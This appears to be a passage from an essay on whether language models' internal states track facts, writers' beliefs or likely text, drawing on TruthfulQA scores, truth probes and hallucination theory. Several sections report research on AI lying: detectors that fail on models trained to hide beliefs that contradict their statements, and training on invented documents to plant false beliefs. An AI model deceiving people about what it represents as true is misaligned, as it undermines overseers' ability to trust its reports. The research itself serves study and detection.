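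Lin and colleagues judged the answers of several models, including four sizes of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. They also gave the largest GPT-3 model prompts that encouraged or discouraged truthful answers.

| GPT-3 model | True answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million weights | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% |
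| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, truthful answers encouraged | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| 175 billion, truthful answers discouraged | 12.5% | 10.9% |

A person with internet access gave true answers to 94 per cent of a sample of the questions.

The larger models gave fewer true answers, as we would expect on the corpus-directed reading. But "I have no comment" counted as true, and the smallest model often scored with such empty answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly and then levelled off, so the larger models mostly replaced empty answers with false ones. Empty answers can't fully explain the decline, though, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model couldn't score by giving one.

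The choice of questions may have exaggerated the trend. To build just over half of the test, Lin and colleagues dropped questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. On the rest, which they hadn't filtered this way, the largest model did slightly better than the second largest, though still worse than the smallest. However, the decline also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, a model family that wasn't used in the filtering. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the problem was specific to misconceptions.

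The prompts had a large effect, which somewhat supports the source-directed reading. But about 37 of the 58 percentage points under the encouraging prompt came from uninformative answers, so the prompt mainly made the model less likely to give a definite answer.

Later results show that the trend with size does not hold for all models. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared published scores for 63 pretrained models from 16 families. In the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion weights, TruthfulQA scores fell as scores on a commonsense reasoning test rose, with a correlation of −0.99. Among larger models from several families, the two scores rose together. The model size at which the relationship reversed varied from 120 million to 7 billion weights, and families trained on carefully selected text showed no decline.

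The rise could come from the larger models starting to track the facts, as a supporter of the world-directed reading could say, or from better prediction of text. Questions about broken mirrors often appear in articles that correct the superstition, and a better predictor would recognise such an article. If selecting the training text made the difference, that is also what we would expect of models that follow their corpus.

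TruthfulQA scores may be unreliable. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a few simple rules scored 79.6 per cent on the multiple-choice version without using the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, which offers one true and one false answer of similar length and form. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was trained further as a chat model, probably came close to human performance on it. But *Judging by the Cover* reports that six surface features, such as word count and the number of negations, still help separate true answers from false ones.

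Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, followed individual OLMo3 models through pretraining. They gave each model a list of obviously true and obviously false claims with the correct labels, then asked it to label a less obvious one, such as the true but false-sounding claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. The model could label claims by whether they were true or by whether they sounded true, since both fit the examples. During training, the models switched back and forth between the two, while their average loss appeared stable. Such cases are probably too rare to affect the average much, so we can't tell from a low average loss whether a model will follow the facts when they sound wrong.

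### Standards for a state that tracks truth

A model that writes a falsehood may still have an internal state that marks it as false. In the earlier example, a state for Canberra could help the model predict a pupil who writes "Sydney". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four standards for treating such a state as something like a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

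Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement is that the state should be mostly right about things the model has had a good chance to learn, such as where cities are. They require this because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well.

To be coherent, a state that marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also mark "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the denial of either as false. It should also be coherent for sentences that combine claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

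Uniformity requires that we can read the state the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or plants. Otherwise we couldn't use it to find out what the model represents as true on a subject where we don't already know.

Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion says that a model should use the state as a belief when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by switching the state from "true" to "false" and checking whether the output changes to match. Herrmann and Levinstein add that replacing false beliefs with true ones should generally improve a model's performance, whatever its task. This is doubtful when a pretrained model predicts text that repeats popular misconceptions, since a true belief about mirrors could make it worse at predicting what superstitious people write.

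In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that two existing methods for reading beliefs off a model failed in basic ways. One probe was trained only on statements without negation, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Its accuracy on a set of common facts was over 80 per cent, but fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added statements containing "not". The probe had learned to detect something that correlated with truth in its training examples, perhaps which words tend to go together.

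Adding negations removes one such substitute for truth, but others remain. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "believed by most Westerners" and "accepted by scientists" match truth on almost any list of settled facts. Requiring coherence doesn't exclude them. It doesn't even exclude truth in an imaginary world, because the statements true there are consistent with one another.

### False sentences that are likely text

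"The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but "France" is a likely word after "The city of Paris is not in". If a probe has found a state that tracks only how likely the text is, the probe should group this sentence with the true ones. If the state tracks the facts, the probe should mark the sentence as false. It should do the same if the state tracks what the writer believes, because hardly anyone believes that Paris is outside France. Marking the sentence as false would therefore be evidence against the simplest corpus-directed reading, but it wouldn't distinguish between the other two.

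Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran tests of this kind on Llama 2. They measured how closely the truth of a statement went with the logarithm of the probability that the largest model gave it:

| Type of statement | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| "The city of [city] is in [country]" | 0.85 |
| The same with "not" | −0.63 |
| "The Spanish word [word] means [English word]" | 0.95 |
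| The same with "not" | −0.89 |

They then trained a probe to tell likely from unlikely text, using passages that stated no facts. It classified the Spanish translations accurately but did worse than chance on sets where true statements tended to be unlikely. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised better. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations.

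This is good evidence that the models' activity contains information about truth beyond how likely a sentence is. It only partly meets the standard of uniformity. In the middle-sized model, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was the opposite of the one for "smaller than" statements, though the two directions agreed in the largest model.

To test whether the model uses the direction their probe had found, Marks and Tegmark gave it labelled examples, such as the false claim that "fruta" means "goat", followed by a new statement and the words "This statement is:". They then shifted the model's activity along that direction. On their scale, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse. With a probe trained on statements about cities and their negations, the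 shift scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for true into false in the middle-sized model.

But the direction for likely text also scored 0.70 and 0.54. The new statements were the Spanish translations without "not", where truth and probability almost coincide, so this experiment separates them poorly. Repeating it with the negated statements would be more informative. The prompt also asked for a verdict, so the next word in the text was "TRUE" or "FALSE". To show that the state helps a pretrained model with its usual task, researchers would have to measure how the shift affects the model's loss on ordinary writing.

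A supporter of the corpus-directed reading can still explain the results by pointing to the text that follows false statements. People correct such statements, argue with them or label them false, so a state that marked a sentence as false could be about these later words rather than about Paris.

### The facts and the speaker's belief

To separate the world-directed reading from the source-directed one, we need a speaker who is wrong. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) studied such speakers using three chat models, all of which had further training after pretraining. In one test, the prompt told a model to play Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. If a truth probe reads a state about the facts, it should rate 42 above 13. If the state is about what Nora believes, the probe should rate 13 higher. If the state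 is about likely text, the ratings should depend on which answer the prompt makes more probable.

In a separate test of likelihood, the prompt contained wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, which made a false answer more likely than a true one. In a third test, the true answer disobeyed the prompt's instructions and the false answer followed them. When the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the true answer appeared as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]".

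Von Klinski and colleagues also put true and false answers after the same instruction to play someone with mistaken beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Each score is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe always rates the false answer higher.

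| How the probe learned | Truth against likelihood | Truth against Nora's belief | Truth against obedience | Both answers after the same role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From plain statements, in a chat format | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| From the question "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| From plain statements and orders to answer wrongly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The last probe, the researchers' own, was trained partly on questions where the prompt called for a wrong answer, so it had to learn to distinguish the true answer from the requested or likely one. Its high score in the final column is more impressive because its training did not include the roles tested there.

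These results show that a chat model's activity can distinguish the facts from what the current speaker believes, but they don't rule out every version of the source-directed reading. Further training gives a chat model a default speaker, the helpful assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what this assistant would normally say, and they used only questions that the assistant answered correctly. The probe could therefore be detecting what the assistant would say, even while the model plays someone else.

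A pretrained model has no such assistant, so the results may not carry over to it. Von Klinski and colleagues also didn't change the models' activity, so they haven't shown that the models use what the probe finds.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) evaluated lie detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Every detector that relied on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

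### Truth as a guide to many writers

Even a probe that met all four standards in a pretrained model would not show whether the world-directed or the source-directed reading is correct. A state that tracked the truth could help a model predict many different writers, like the shared list of capitals described earlier. On the world-directed reading, that state is about the facts themselves, while on the source-directed reading it is about what people generally believe, or what well-informed people believe.

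The same difficulty affects arguments based on disagreement between a model's states and its output. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) reports that past studies sometimes found that truth probes disagreed with the probability a model gives to a statement, and that the probes tended to be more accurate. Some researchers concluded that the models lie. But a pretrained model could have a state for what experts believe and still give a high probability to a popular mistake, because most writers aren't experts.

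Marks and Tegmark accept that their simple statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe. Misconceptions can, because most people believe them while a minority knows the truth. If a probe's output matched the facts about mirrors, we could rule out the view that it tracks the majority's opinion, but it might still track the opinion of the well-informed minority.

To exclude that as well, we would need a fact that even well-informed writers get wrong but that can be inferred from other text. Suppose researchers trained a model only on writing from before 1500, including detailed tables of where the planets appeared in the sky. Nearly every astronomer would say that the Sun goes round the Earth. If the model's truth state matched this claim, it would be false on the world-directed reading and correct on the source-directed reading, and we could not tell which description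 was right by measuring the model's activity. If the state instead matched what the tables imply, it would be much harder to maintain that it was about the astronomers' beliefs.

Neither Marks and Tegmark nor von Klinski and colleagues tested anything like this. Such a result would probably be hard to get, given that the model that predicted planetary orbits did so without learning about gravity.

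### Training on invented facts

Researchers can also create the disagreement by training a model on documents that assert something false. Suppose hundreds of invented articles report that Finland now drives on the left. If the resulting states are only about wording like that of the articles, the model's predictions should change mainly in similarly worded passages. If the states are about Finland, the change should spread to anything that depends on the side of the road, such as where a Finnish bus has its doors or what drivers do at the Swedish border. If they are about writers, the change should also spread, but only in texts whose writers would have heard and believed the news.

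In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied how far invented claims spread in this way. They asked models questions several steps removed from a claim, challenged them to defend it, and used probes to compare it with what the models already knew. Claims taught by training on invented documents often passed these tests, whereas claims only stated in a prompt did not. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world often failed. They were easier to dislodge, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

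The spread counts against the view that the states are only about particular phrases. But the successful cases show that a probe can classify an invented claim as true. Supporters of the world-directed reading can say the model now has a false belief, while supporters of the source-directed reading can say it has correctly learned what the documents' writers claim. Both readings can explain why claims that contradict basic knowledge are weaker, since such claims conflict with a great deal of other text. A more useful test would vary the writer. If the model still described Finns as driving on the right when the writer hadn't heard the news, its output would depend on the writer's belief as well as on the claim.

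Wen and colleagues ran a related experiment on pretrained models, using a made-up name for a real city. They trained OLMo3 on statements such as "Distance from city123 to Beijing is 1800 km", then asked which city city123 was. One distance narrows the location to a circle, two usually narrow it to two points, and a third can identify it. To name the city, the model has to combine these statements with information it already has about other cities. Models from some stages of pretraining did this much better than models from others, and the ability appeared and disappeared as training continued.

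Success would show that the new name had become connected to an existing state for the city, but not whether that state was about the city or about how people write about it. To help tell these apart, researchers could choose distances that place "city123" in the middle of the Pacific, where there is no city for people to write about. If the model then predicted further distances correctly, it would have to be using something more like a map, because it couldn't take them from an existing city's name.

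### Facts that appear only once

A model can also write falsehoods when its corpus contains none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that we should expect this with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because knowing a person's name and job doesn't help to work out the date.

If a stranger's birthday is missing from the corpus, the best prediction on all three readings spreads the probability evenly over the dates. The readings differ over whether the model would be uncertain about the text, the writer or the birthday. On the source-directed reading, the model could be right that the writer knows the date but have no information about which date the writer has in mind.

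Kalai and colleagues start from the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A text generator can do this task by counting a statement as valid when it gives the statement a high enough probability. So if a model can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones, it can't reliably generate true ones. They show that when the statements to judge are an equal mix of valid ones and random errors, the rate of false output is at least twice the rate of mistaken judgements, apart from small corrections.

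They then estimate how often a birthday will come up that a model couldn't have learned. Suppose every text in a corpus gives one person's birthday, and the same random process chooses the person each time. If we add one more text, its subject is as likely to appear nowhere else as the subject of any other text in the collection. So if 20 per cent of the texts are about people mentioned only once, roughly 20 per cent of new texts will be about people who weren't in the model's training data. We should then expect a well-calibrated pretrained model to give a false date in at least about 20 per cent of cases.

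Log loss discourages the model from avoiding these falsehoods by writing that it doesn't know. People who write "Her birthday is" usually know the date and give it. Spreading the probability evenly over 365 dates gives a loss of log 365, or about 5.90. Reserving half the probability for an admission of ignorance raises the loss to about 6.59 whenever the text gives a date. Putting 0.99 on a single guess raises it to about 10.5 on average.

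The model produces a definite date because writers do, even though its probabilities favour no date over any other. When software picks one of the 365 dates, the sentence will almost certainly be false, but none of the three readings requires us to call the state behind it false. With the superstition about mirrors, by contrast, the model may give a false answer a high probability. We have to look at the probabilities as well as the sentences to tell the two cases apart.
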